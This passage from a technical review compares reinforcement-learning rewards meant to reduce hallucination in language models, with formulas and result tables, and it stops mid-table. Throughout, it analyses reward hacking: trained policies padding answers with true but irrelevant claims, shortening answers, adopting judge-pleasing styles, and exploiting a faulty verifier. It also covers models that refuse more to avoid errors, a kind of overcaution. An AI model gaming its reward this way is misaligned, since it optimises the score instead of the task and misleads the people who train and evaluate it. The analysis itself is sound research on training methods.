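The team's tests of alternative rewards give better evidence about the argument itself. Turning VeriScore into a binary reward, with a pass mark of 0.5, still made general answers worse. Rewarding the percentage of claims without a contradiction led the model to add true but less relevant statements. When Qwen3-32B rated answers from 0 to 10 instead of passing or failing them, the model being trained adopted styles that Qwen3-32B scored higher. A binary score therefore did not prevent exploitation on its own, but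 it worked when the checker also judged the answer as a whole and failed it for a single contradiction.

Even then, the policy could exploit the reward by giving short, uninformative answers. This happened when the weight on the KL penalty was 0.001, and raising the weight to 0.003 prevented it. The right setting seems to depend on the model, since the main 8B run used 0.001 and still kept its AlpacaEval score. A developer who adopts Binary RAR would have to tune this weight and check the answers for lost detail.

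A binary reward also doesn't prevent reward hacking when the checker accepts wrong answers, even though it removes partial credit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a controlled GRPO experiment on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each answer. Over 20 rounds, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. More than half of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong from the start, so the results don't indicate what would happen with a good fact-checker.

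### Applying the penalty after the task is done well

In medicine, an answer that omits a warning sign can do as much harm as one that contains an error. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Baichuan trained a 235-billion-parameter medical model to avoid both faults. Its predecessor was rewarded for meeting weighted criteria for a good reply. Once it met the common criteria, it tended to add rarer clinical details to earn a few more points, which increased the risk of hallucination.

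The obvious correction is to subtract the share of false claims from the task reward. The team identified two ways to exploit this. The model can pad its answer with true statements, so that the false ones make up a smaller share, or it can write less and become overcautious. Their alternative is

reward = task score + gate × factual score

The task score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answer meets its criteria. The factual score is the negative of the weighted share of claims that the checker labels as refuted or uncertain.

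To limit padding, the system groups claims with similar meanings and counts one from each group. Suppose 2 of an answer's 20 claims are false, so the penalty is 0.10. Without grouping, adding 20 true statements would halve the penalty to 0.05. If those statements only repeat four ideas, grouping counts them as four claims, and the penalty falls only to 0.083 (2 of 24).

The system also weights each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer. Dou and colleagues intend this to give more weight to the central diagnosis than to marginal remarks, but the formula may not do so reliably. A platitude that fills its own short sentence matches that sentence almost perfectly, so it could get more weight than a drug dose within a long sentence, which may match less closely.

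The gate controls how much of the penalty applies:

gate = σ( 10 × (task score − 0.85) / 0.2 )

Less than 1% of the penalty applies at a task score of 0.75, half at 0.85, and more than 99% at 0.95. A model that still answers badly can therefore improve without learning to say less. But the reward barely penalises false claims in poor answers, even though the model may be most likely to invent things when it can't do the task well.

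The gate can also lower the total reward when the task score improves. If 20% of an answer's weighted claims fail the check, the total reward is 0.78 at a task score of 0.80 but 0.72 at 0.90. This reversal occurs near the middle of the gate when more than 8% of the claims fail. It should affect few of the finished model's answers, because the model's average failure rate is about 4.5%, but it could matter earlier in training or on difficult cases.

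The table compares the model with a version trained without the factual reward. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical answers.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 without the factual reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The factual reward nearly halved both kinds of error but lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. In a separate comparison from an earlier checkpoint, the hallucination rate rose to about 8% without a factual reward and fell to about 3.5% with the gated one. A fixed penalty reduced the rate by a similar amount but severely lowered the HealthBench score. With the gated reward, that score was about 0.665, compared with 0.68 without a factual reward. These results support the new design, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the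 gate from the effects of grouping and weighting.

The results come from a developer's own evaluation, which used a stricter version of the training checker that extracted claims with GPT-5 and ran new searches for each one. The comparison also reports error rates without the number of claims, so padding the answers with extra claims could have lowered the rates.

To speed up training, the system used an 8-billion-parameter model to extract claims, though it found only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found. The system also saved its verdicts and reused them for claims with a similar meaning, which cut external searches by about 85%. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it could treat two claims with slightly different doses as the same. It could therefore miss a wrong dose, which is a serious error in medicine.

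The team used probes to compare the model's claims with what its activations indicated it had learned. After training with the factual reward, the two agreed for 44.9% of refuted claims, a higher share than before. More of the remaining errors were therefore misconceptions rather than claims that conflicted with the model's own knowledge. The reward seems to have done more to keep the model within what it knew than to teach it new facts.

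### Paying for the points an answer should cover

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each question a rubric of up to 25 points that a good answer should cover. The rubric identifies what an answer is missing, unlike a count of supported claims or a judge's preference. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a rubric, and a third model merges the two and marks each point as required or optional.

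Coverage is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer covers. Once it covers them all, optional points can add up to 0.2. The recommended reward combines this with an all-or-nothing check:

reward = 0.5 × G + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × R

G is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradictory sentence, and R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the starting model's. The group's earlier *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a similar all-or-nothing check. It also penalised bad format and poor information density, but had no list of what the answer should contain.

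The team calls the new combination soft, but an answer with even one unsupported sentence can't score more than 0.5, the minimum for a fully supported answer. Unlike a plain all-or-nothing reward, the combination also penalises omissions. If a question has eight required points, dropping one lowers the reward by 0.04, so doing so raises the expected reward only if it increases the answer's chance of being fully supported by more than 8 percentage points. With G alone, any increase in that chance would be enough. Coverage also lets GRPO rank answers when every answer in a group contains an error.

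Wang and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of which included documents. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The first three measures are averages over four sets of factual tasks, and the last is how often a judge preferred the model's creative writing to that of a fixed model.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative writing |
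|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| G | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| G, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| G and coverage | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| G, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Coverage | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

Using G alone as the reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but it made answers shorter and the model worse at creative writing, where unsupported statements are acceptable. Using coverage alone had the opposite effects. The recommended reward improved all three qualities, though the share of fully supported answers rose only modestly. Longer answers contain more claims that could be unsupported, so the improvement per claim was probably larger.

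The row with detail and relevance is based on the Meta team's reward, but it replaces precision with G. It therefore shows that counting claims does little to fix an all-or-nothing reward, but it does not show how the Meta team's formula would have performed.

The loss of coverage under G is probably overstated for Qwen. On biographies written without documents, the untrained model's coverage averaged 39%, while every trained version scored below 5%. One judge also scored the other untrained model below 5%. This pattern suggests a problem with the baseline measurement. Without that set, coverage would be 48% before training, 43% with G and 65% with the recommended reward, which makes the loss small and the benefit of the rubric clearer.

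Results for the other model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, are stronger evidence that an all-or-nothing reward can make answers less informative. In early runs with G, its answers became so short within a few steps that the team added a penalty for very short ones. Even so, training with G, or with G plus detail and relevance, cut its claims from 19.4 per answer to about 9 and its coverage from 36% to between 16% and 22%. The paper's main and detailed tables swap the results of these two rewards, but the loss is large for both rewards. The recommended reward raised coverage to 46% and the share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to 38.2%.

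The same procedure produced the rubrics for training and evaluation, so some of the gain in coverage may reflect what those rubric writers tend to ask for. CL-bench is a more independent test because its checklists come from other researchers. With the recommended reward, Qwen's score on CL-bench rose only from 12.6% to 13.6%, and the DeepSeek model's rose from 6.4% to 9.5%.

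## Online reinforcement learning that checks reasoning steps against evidence

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, but a reward for correct answers does not depend on those steps. Suppose a model is asked which country a film's director came from. It names the wrong director in its reasoning, but that person and the real director were both French, so the answer is right and earns the full reward. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training makes the false sentence more likely along with the correct answer.

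In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in small models. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B questions about news articles and had a judge compare its answers and reasoning with each article. The articles supported 67.4% of the answers, but only 6.0% of the responses had reasoning with no unfaithful sentences. Some of the flagged sentences may have been harmless transitions. When they trained the model with GRPO to give correct answers, the share of faithful answers rose, but the share of fully faithful reasoning fell.

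### What the theory behind FSPO proves

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that training on final answers makes models hallucinate more. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-V3 gave truthful answers 53.0% of the time and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, 45.2%. Li and Ng also read 200 cases from another test that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to a false reasoning step. But the two models differ in more than their reward, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward caused the extra errors.

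Their explanation consists of three theorems about a policy that earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The first concerns noise in the training updates. If p is the chance of a correct answer and g is the size of the update that a correct answer produces, then

variance of the update = p × (1 − p) × g²

The proof treats all correct answers as producing the same update. For a given g, the variance is highest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p falls, although Li and Ng describe it as extremely high when p is small. The noise relative to the average update, √((1 − p) / p), does grow as p falls, from 1 at p = 0.5 to about 10 at p = 0.01. With GRPO, the problem appears as groups with no correct answer, from which the policy learns nothing. At p = 0.01, these make up about 92% of groups of eight responses.

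The second theorem states that the policy has to stay fairly random. This follows almost directly from its assumption that every untried answer keeps at least some minimum probability. The theorem doesn't establish that a policy needs such a minimum to maximise its reward. A policy that always gives the one correct answer has no randomness and earns the highest possible reward. The paper also argues for a link from randomness to hallucination but doesn't prove it.

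According to the third theorem, a policy that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so its updates are zero and it doesn't change. The proof covers only policies that give that answer with a probability of exactly 1, which language models never quite reach. In practice the difference hardly matters, because if the correct answer has a probability of one in a million, training will almost never sample it.

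The first and third theorems help explain why training can fail to correct a mistake, but they don't show that training creates new mistakes. None of the three theorems includes a term for whether a reasoning step is true.

### How FSPO scores each sentence

Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), the method that Li and Ng propose, splits the reasoning into sentences and compares each with supplied evidence. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if it is neutral, such as "Wait, let me check". The reward for a response is

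reward = answer score + average sentence score

where the answer score is 1 or 0. GRPO turns the rewards into an advantage A for each response, and FSPO then adjusts the sign for each sentence:

- tokens in a supported sentence get +|A|
- tokens in a contradicted sentence get −|A|
- tokens in a neutral sentence keep A

Suppose a response has two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted, and ends in a correct answer. Its reward is 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 1.25. If this reward gives the response an advantage of 0.8, training makes the supported and neutral sentences more likely and the contradicted one less likely. In a response with an advantage of −0.8, training still makes supported sentences more likely.

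Li and Ng present this as a way to escape the trap in their third theorem, because a policy can now learn from a wrong answer. It works as long as the responses in a group differ in their reasoning. If the policy writes the same response every time, every advantage is 0, so changing the sign has no effect.

Responses can also earn reward through padding. A response made of sentences copied from the evidence earns a full point from the sentence scores even if its answer is wrong, which is as much as a correct answer reached through neutral sentences earns.

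The training data combined 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia passages, with about 8,000 mathematics problems that used an ordinary answer reward. HHEM-2.1, an entailment classifier, checked the sentences. The table shows scores before and after training. HalluQA is a Chinese test similar to TruthfulQA, and in HaluEval-QA a model must pick the true answer from two.

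| Model | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | HaluEval-QA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains are large, but the comparison is with untrained models. The HaluEval-QA scores also look odd, because guessing should score about 50% but one reasoning model scored 11.6%. This suggests that many responses failed for reasons other than wrong answers, such as stopping early or not matching the required format, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format.

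A comparison with GRPO on the same data is more informative. On HaluEval-QA and MATH-500, FSPO did better than GRPO trained with the answer reward alone or with both rewards but no sign changes. Its reasoning also had a higher factuality score than GRPO's at a similar length. HaluEval-QA accuracy improved as the factual training data increased to 2,000 questions, but was worse with 4,000 or 8,000.

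### KnowRL and the reward for refusing

FSPO has no separate reward for admitting ignorance. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, combine such a reward with a check on the reasoning:

reward = format + answer + share of supported facts

The format term is 1 or −1. The answer term is 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only above about two-thirds confidence. For the last term, GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into atomic facts and checks each against retrieved reference text. A wrong answer with fully supported reasoning earns 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, while a refusal with no supported facts earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The answer term can therefore outweigh any gain from better reasoning.

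The team trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models with GRPO and tested them on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Its number of correct answers stayed at five, and that of Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview fell from seven to six. The models made fewer false statements only because they declined more questions.

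Training the DeepSeek model with different parts of the reward shows how much the fact check contributed. The Chinese results come from 300 questions in a similar test.

| Reward | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: refused | Chinese: wrong | Chinese: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.0% | 20.3% | 68.3% | 25.7% |
| Format | 74.0% | 24.0% | 74.3% | 20.0% |
| Format and facts | 80.7% | 17.3% | 75.3% | 17.3% |
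| Format and answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 41.0% | 55.0% |
| All three | 57.7% | 40.7% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| All three, refusal scored −1 | 78.7% | 20.3% | 84.3% | 8.7% |

Adding the fact check to the format and answer terms lowered wrong answers by three percentage points (nine questions) in English but raised them by 17 points in Chinese. Without the reward for refusals, almost all the benefit disappeared. The fact check may still improve the reasoning itself, since the share of supported facts rose during training. However, training rewarded that share, and the responses also became much shorter.

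Ren and colleagues repeated the evaluation with five sampled responses per question. The DeepSeek model's wrong answers fell from 62.5% to 48.3%, and its correct answers also fell, from 3.2% to 2.8%. Scores on GPQA and competition mathematics rose slightly, so the training doesn't seem to have damaged general reasoning.

### Whether search agents use what they find

A search agent alternates between reasoning, writing queries and reading the results. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures of whether these steps are consistent with each other. Think–search faithfulness means that each query follows from the reasoning before it. Information–think faithfulness means that the next reasoning step uses the retrieved passages. Think–answer faithfulness means that the final reasoning supports the answer, which the team tests by looking for the answer's words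 in that reasoning.

Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with PPO to give correct answers, answered 43.3% of HotpotQA questions correctly. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, it scored 0.564 on information–think faithfulness, which measures how well an agent's reasoning reflects the information it retrieved. It scored higher, at 0.817, on whether its queries followed from its reasoning. DeSA-7B was nearly as accurate, at 42.4%, but scored only 0.160 on information–think faithfulness.

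A low score doesn't always mean hallucination. A version of Search-R1 with an added format reward scored 0.236, and when Zhou and colleagues read its responses, they found that it often issued the next query without discussing the passages. The judge counts this omission as unfaithful, although it is not a false statement.

Their training method, VERITAS, adds two small terms to Search-R1's reward:

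reward = correct answer + 0.05 × information–think + 0.02 × think–answer

To score responses during training, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model to reproduce the labels. Its labels matched one author's on 91 of 100 examples. The team rewarded the policy only for correct answers during the first epoch (one pass through the data), then phased in the new reward terms over half an epoch.

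The best version used only the information–think term. Averaged over seven question sets, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7% and information–think faithfulness rose from 0.608 to 0.697. Accuracy improved on all seven sets, and three runs with different random seeds gave 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%, so the small gain seems real. The faithfulness gain is less certain because it was measured with the same reward model that supplied the training signal.

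The delayed start limited over-optimisation. With the faithfulness reward active from the beginning, faithfulness reached 0.766 but accuracy was only 43.3%.

### Restarting from the last faithful step

Nie and colleagues use supplied documents and much smaller models. Their method, FaithRL, checks each sentence with HHEM-2.1, the same classifier as in FSPO. It cuts the response at the first unfaithful sentence and has the policy write a new continuation from the faithful part, so the original and new responses share a beginning. If the original gets a reward of −1 and the new one gets 1, the rewards for the shared part average 0, while training discourages the original ending and encourages the new one.

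FaithRL also scores the sentences directly. If the answer is wrong, every reasoning token gets −1. If it is right, tokens get 1 in faithful sentences and −1 in unfaithful ones. On its own, this scoring would reward a policy for restating one safe fact, so FaithRL deducts 0.2 points from a faithful sentence that closely resembles an earlier one, and more for further repetitions. It separately penalises repeated phrases.

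The team trained on 8,000 questions from the same two sources as FSPO and tested on five sets of questions with supplied text. In the next table, faithfulness is the share of answers that a judge found supported by the text, and accuracy measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Training | DeepSeek 1.5B: faithfulness | DeepSeek 1.5B: accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B: faithfulness | Qwen3-1.7B: accuracy |
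|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9% | 90.1% | 69.3% |
| GRPO, answer reward | 77.3% | 38.7% | 81.8% | 69.9% |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2% | 90.2% | 69.5% |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

FaithRL has the best result in every column, but the rival methods may not have performed as well as they can. GRPO made the DeepSeek model less accurate than it was before training, even though it rewarded accuracy. FSPO used four times the number of factual questions that worked best for Li and Ng.

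Most of the gain in faithfulness came from the new continuations. Without them, the DeepSeek model's faithfulness was 67.2%, barely above its level before training, though its accuracy still improved to 54.3%. Scoring the sentences was apparently not enough to make the answers more faithful without examples of a better next step.

The reasoning also improved. On NewsQA, the set of questions about news articles, the share of unfaithful sentences in responses with correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen. Qwen3-32B, which was not used in the reward, judged which sentences were unfaithful.

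### Allowing for mistakes by the checker

Step rewards depend on many small verdicts, and some will be wrong. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses two sources of noise. A sentence can contain both a true and a false claim, so FARCA has GPT-4o extract the claims and identify the words each one came from. The checker can also reach a verdict for bad reasons, so FARCA estimates how far to trust it.

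To do this, FARCA removes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and runs the checker again. If the verdict really rested on that sentence, the score should change. With h as the checker's score from 0 to 1,

r = 2h − 1

w = σ( (change in r − 0.16) / 0.2 )

new advantage = (1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

Here w is the reliability weight, and 0.16 is the median change in a sample of the training data. Suppose a response has an advantage of −1 and includes a fact with h = 0.9, so r is 0.8. If removing the evidence lowers h to 0.3, w is 0.99 and the fact's words get an advantage of about +0.79. If h falls only to 0.88, w is 0.35 and the advantage is −0.36, so the verdict reduces the penalty but does not reverse it.

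In a pilot study with human labels, verdicts that depended more on the removed sentence were more often correct with all three checkers tested. But the rule can reward hallucination. If the policy invents something the evidence never mentions, h is close to 0 both before and after the removal, so the change is about 0 and w is only 0.31. In a response with an advantage of +1, the invented fact still gets about +0.38, so training makes it more likely. A true fact stated in two evidence sentences also gets a low weight, because removing one leaves the other.

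Xie and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,523 mathematics problems. The table averages the published scores on TruthfulQA, HalluQA, HaluEval-QA and SimpleQA.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B: factual tests | Qwen2.5-3B: MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B: factual tests | Llama-3.2-3B: MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 32.2 | 13.5 | 27.2 |
| GRPO, mathematics only | 9.7 | 54.8 | 7.4 | 42.6 |
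| GRPO, all data | 23.2 | 53.2 | 18.0 | 41.2 |
| KnowRL | 22.7 | 51.8 | 18.0 | 41.0 |
| FSPO | 20.0 | 36.2 | 16.2 | 40.4 |
| FARCA | 25.4 | 63.2 | 20.6 | 47.8 |

The choice of training questions mattered more than the step checks. Training on mathematics alone nearly halved the factual scores, and adding 2,000 factual questions with an ordinary answer reward raised them above their starting level. FARCA added another two to three points. In these runs, KnowRL and FSPO did no better on average than GRPO with the same data, which contrasts with FSPO's original results on larger models.

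FARCA's gain in mathematics is harder to explain. FARCA used ordinary GRPO without fact checks on the mathematics problems, yet Qwen scored ten points higher on MATH-500 with FARCA than with GRPO on all the data. Some other difference between the runs may have contributed, which would also make the smaller factual gain less certain. Removing parts of FARCA gives a closer comparison. The factual average fell from 25.4 to 24.4 without the reliability weights, and by the same amount when each whole sentence received a single score.

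When checks are noisy, FARCA gives doubtful verdicts less weight, while FaithRL accepts the verdict but also samples another continuation and compares the two outcomes. A false alarm in FaithRL may therefore do limited harm if the original ending was as good as the new one, although the error still affects the scores given directly to sentences.

### Whether the supported steps produced the answer

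A reasoning step can agree with the evidence and have no influence on the answer. The policy may already have determined its answer from memory, then written supported sentences because they earn a reward. FSPO, KnowRL and FARCA reward statements that the evidence supports, but their rewards don't test whether the answer depends on those statements. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer was the second most common kind of error among those Li and Ng read, so an answer doesn't always follow from the reasoning before it.

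The think–answer measure in *Beyond Correctness* comes a little closer, but finding the answer's words in the reasoning shows only that the two are consistent, not that the reasoning led to the answer. Other results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that the written discussion of passages is often unnecessary, because the version of Search-R1 that tended to skip it was as accurate on HotpotQA as the original. VERITAS's gains in accuracy and faithfulness also came on different question sets. On Natural Questions, faithfulness rose from 0.762 to 0.933 and accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy rose by 4.2 points while faithfulness stayed near 0.35.

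Nie and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the connection. They used step-by-step ablation, which removes steps to find the part of the reasoning most relevant to the answer. In the untrained DeepSeek model, this key part was fully faithful in 39.1% of responses, while the answer was faithful in 67.4%. At least 28% of responses therefore had a faithful answer even though the key part was not fully faithful. After FaithRL training, the share of unfaithful sentences in the key part of correct responses fell from 19.3% to 5.0%, so the improvement extended to the reasoning most relevant to the answer.

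They also tested whether false reasoning steps lead to errors on other questions. For each response with a correct answer but false steps, GPT-5.2 wrote five new questions based on those steps, and the team kept the one that the model failed most often. The DeepSeek model answered 40.5% of these questions faithfully before training, 52.9% after GRPO with only an answer reward, and 65.5% after FaithRL. Choosing the worst of five lowers the first figure, and any change to the model could improve its score on questions selected for its own failures. The gap between the two trained models is therefore better evidence that correcting the steps helps than their gains over the untrained model.

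A stronger test would replace a supported step in a trained policy's reasoning with a false one and check whether the answer changes. If the answer stayed the same, the reward would have improved the explanation without improving the process that produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues used this kind of intervention in 2023 to study how much answers depend on stated reasoning.

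## The mathematics of guessing, and experiments that reward abstention

A policy can make fewer false statements by declining questions that it would probably get wrong. Whether training teaches it to do so depends on three numbers in the reward: c for a correct answer, a for abstaining and w for a wrong answer. If the policy has a chance p of being right, answering earns p × c + (1 − p) × w on average. That is more than a when

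p > (a − w) / (c − w)

The fraction on the right is the abstention threshold. The table gives it for a plain accuracy reward and for four published rewards, including those from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. The table omits KnowRL's separate terms for format and supported facts.

| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Threshold |
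|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| *Enhancing Reliability* | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Under an accuracy reward, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". A 10% confidence threshold for answering also rewards guessing over abstaining on multiple-choice questions with four options, because a blind guess is right 25% of the time.

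Grader errors also matter more when the threshold is low. Suppose the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, a guess that is certainly wrong then earns 0.1 on average, so abstaining never earns more than guessing. With TruthRL's rewards, the same guess earns −0.8 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining.

The policy doesn't have to calculate p, because GRPO estimates it by sampling. An abstention gets a positive advantage when the share of right answers among the group's attempts is below the threshold. If a group of eight responses has two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the average under TruthRL's reward is −0.25, so training makes abstaining on that question more likely. With four right and two wrong, the average is +0.25 and training makes it less likely. Abstention is penalised only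 if the right answers outnumber the wrong ones, although Wei and colleagues describe it as penalised in every group with a correct answer.

### Why ordinary tests encourage guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic to explain why hallucinations persist. They start with a model's initial training on text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that would help a model tell the true answer from a plausible false one. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the text, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. That estimate applies to a model straight after initial training, and later training could still teach it to abstain.

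They argue that later training often fails to do so because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits ignorance, and developers who tune their models for such scores end up with guessers. Adding a few separate hallucination tests wouldn't change this while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and to score answers as follows:

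right = 1, "I don't know" = 0, wrong = −t / (1 − t)

Putting these values into the formula gives a threshold of exactly t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. A model with 80% confidence in its answer gains 0.2 points on average by answering at t = 75%, but loses 1 point on average at t = 90%.

The published training rewards fit the same scheme. Adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so KnowRL's 2, 1 and −1 are equivalent to 1, 0 and −2, the scheme's values for t = 67%. Each training experiment builds a single, unstated threshold into the reward, so the policy can't learn to be more careful when a user asks for it.

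### Rewards for stated confidence

A policy can also give an answer together with its confidence in it, and leave the user to decide whether that is enough. The reward then has to make honesty about confidence pay. The Brier score, which dates from 1950 and comes from weather forecasting, does this with a squared penalty:

penalty = (q − y)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the policy has a 70% chance of being right.

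| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The average penalty is p × (1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. The squaring matters because, if the penalty were the distance between q and y, a policy with a 70% chance of being right would do best by claiming 100% confidence.

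In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) combine the Brier score with the ordinary reward for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = y − (q − y)²

If the policy states its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², which rises with p, so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This would no longer hold if the Brier term had too much weight. With double weight, an answer with a 20% chance of being right earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

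Damani and colleagues report that ordinary training for correct answers made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it without lowering accuracy, including on question sets outside the training data. Unlike PPO-C, which treats a high score from a reward model as a sign of correctness, RLCR uses an answer key, so a reward model's bias towards confident wording can't affect the training signal. But the Brier score barely penalises small errors in confidence. Stating 80% when the true chance is 70% adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty. A model trained with RLCR also still gives false answers, but with low stated confidence, which helps only if the user or the software acts on it.

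### What happened when abstaining had a price

Wei and colleagues, mostly at Meta and the University of Virginia, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without documents. The table shows Llama's results averaged over the four question sets. R-Tuning is a supervised method that trains the model to reply "I don't know" to the training questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts.

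| Training | No documents: right | Wrong | Abstained | Documents: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, 1 if right and −1 otherwise | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, TruthRL reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two GRPO runs differ in their reward for abstaining, so they are a good test of the argument about guessing. When abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer, models almost stopped abstaining. With TruthRL's reward they continued to abstain, but gave fewer right answers. With documents, Llama gave 7.8 points fewer right answers than under the accuracy reward, and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. At a 50% threshold, losing a right answer is worthwhile if it avoids more than one wrong answer, and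 here it avoided nearly four. Three different judges put TruthRL's share of wrong answers on CRAG at between 18% and 20%, so the result doesn't depend on one grader.

The team also changed the reward for abstaining, which moves the threshold. These are the results on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
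| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6 points. About 63% of the lost answers were therefore right, as expected for questions that the policy has a 50% to 75% chance of answering correctly. When the threshold rose from 25% to 50%, only 13% of the lost answers were right. That is below 25%, so the model with the 25% threshold was evidently still attempting questions that its reward should have trained it to decline.

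Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. However, they judge this by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which already gives abstentions 0 points. If an abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, at about 52 against 49. The right threshold for abstaining depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and no experiment can settle that for every use.

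A more elaborate version gave a full point for abstaining on questions the model had never answered correctly before training. This helped when added to a reward for accuracy alone, but not when added to TruthRL's reward. The team suspects that the list of questions the model couldn't answer went out of date as the model changed.

### Results at other thresholds

The next table compares TruthRL with experiments that used other thresholds. Each cell gives the result before and after training, and the last column is the share of attempted questions that the model got right. The models and tests differ, so the rows don't show which reward is best.

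| Method, model and test | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
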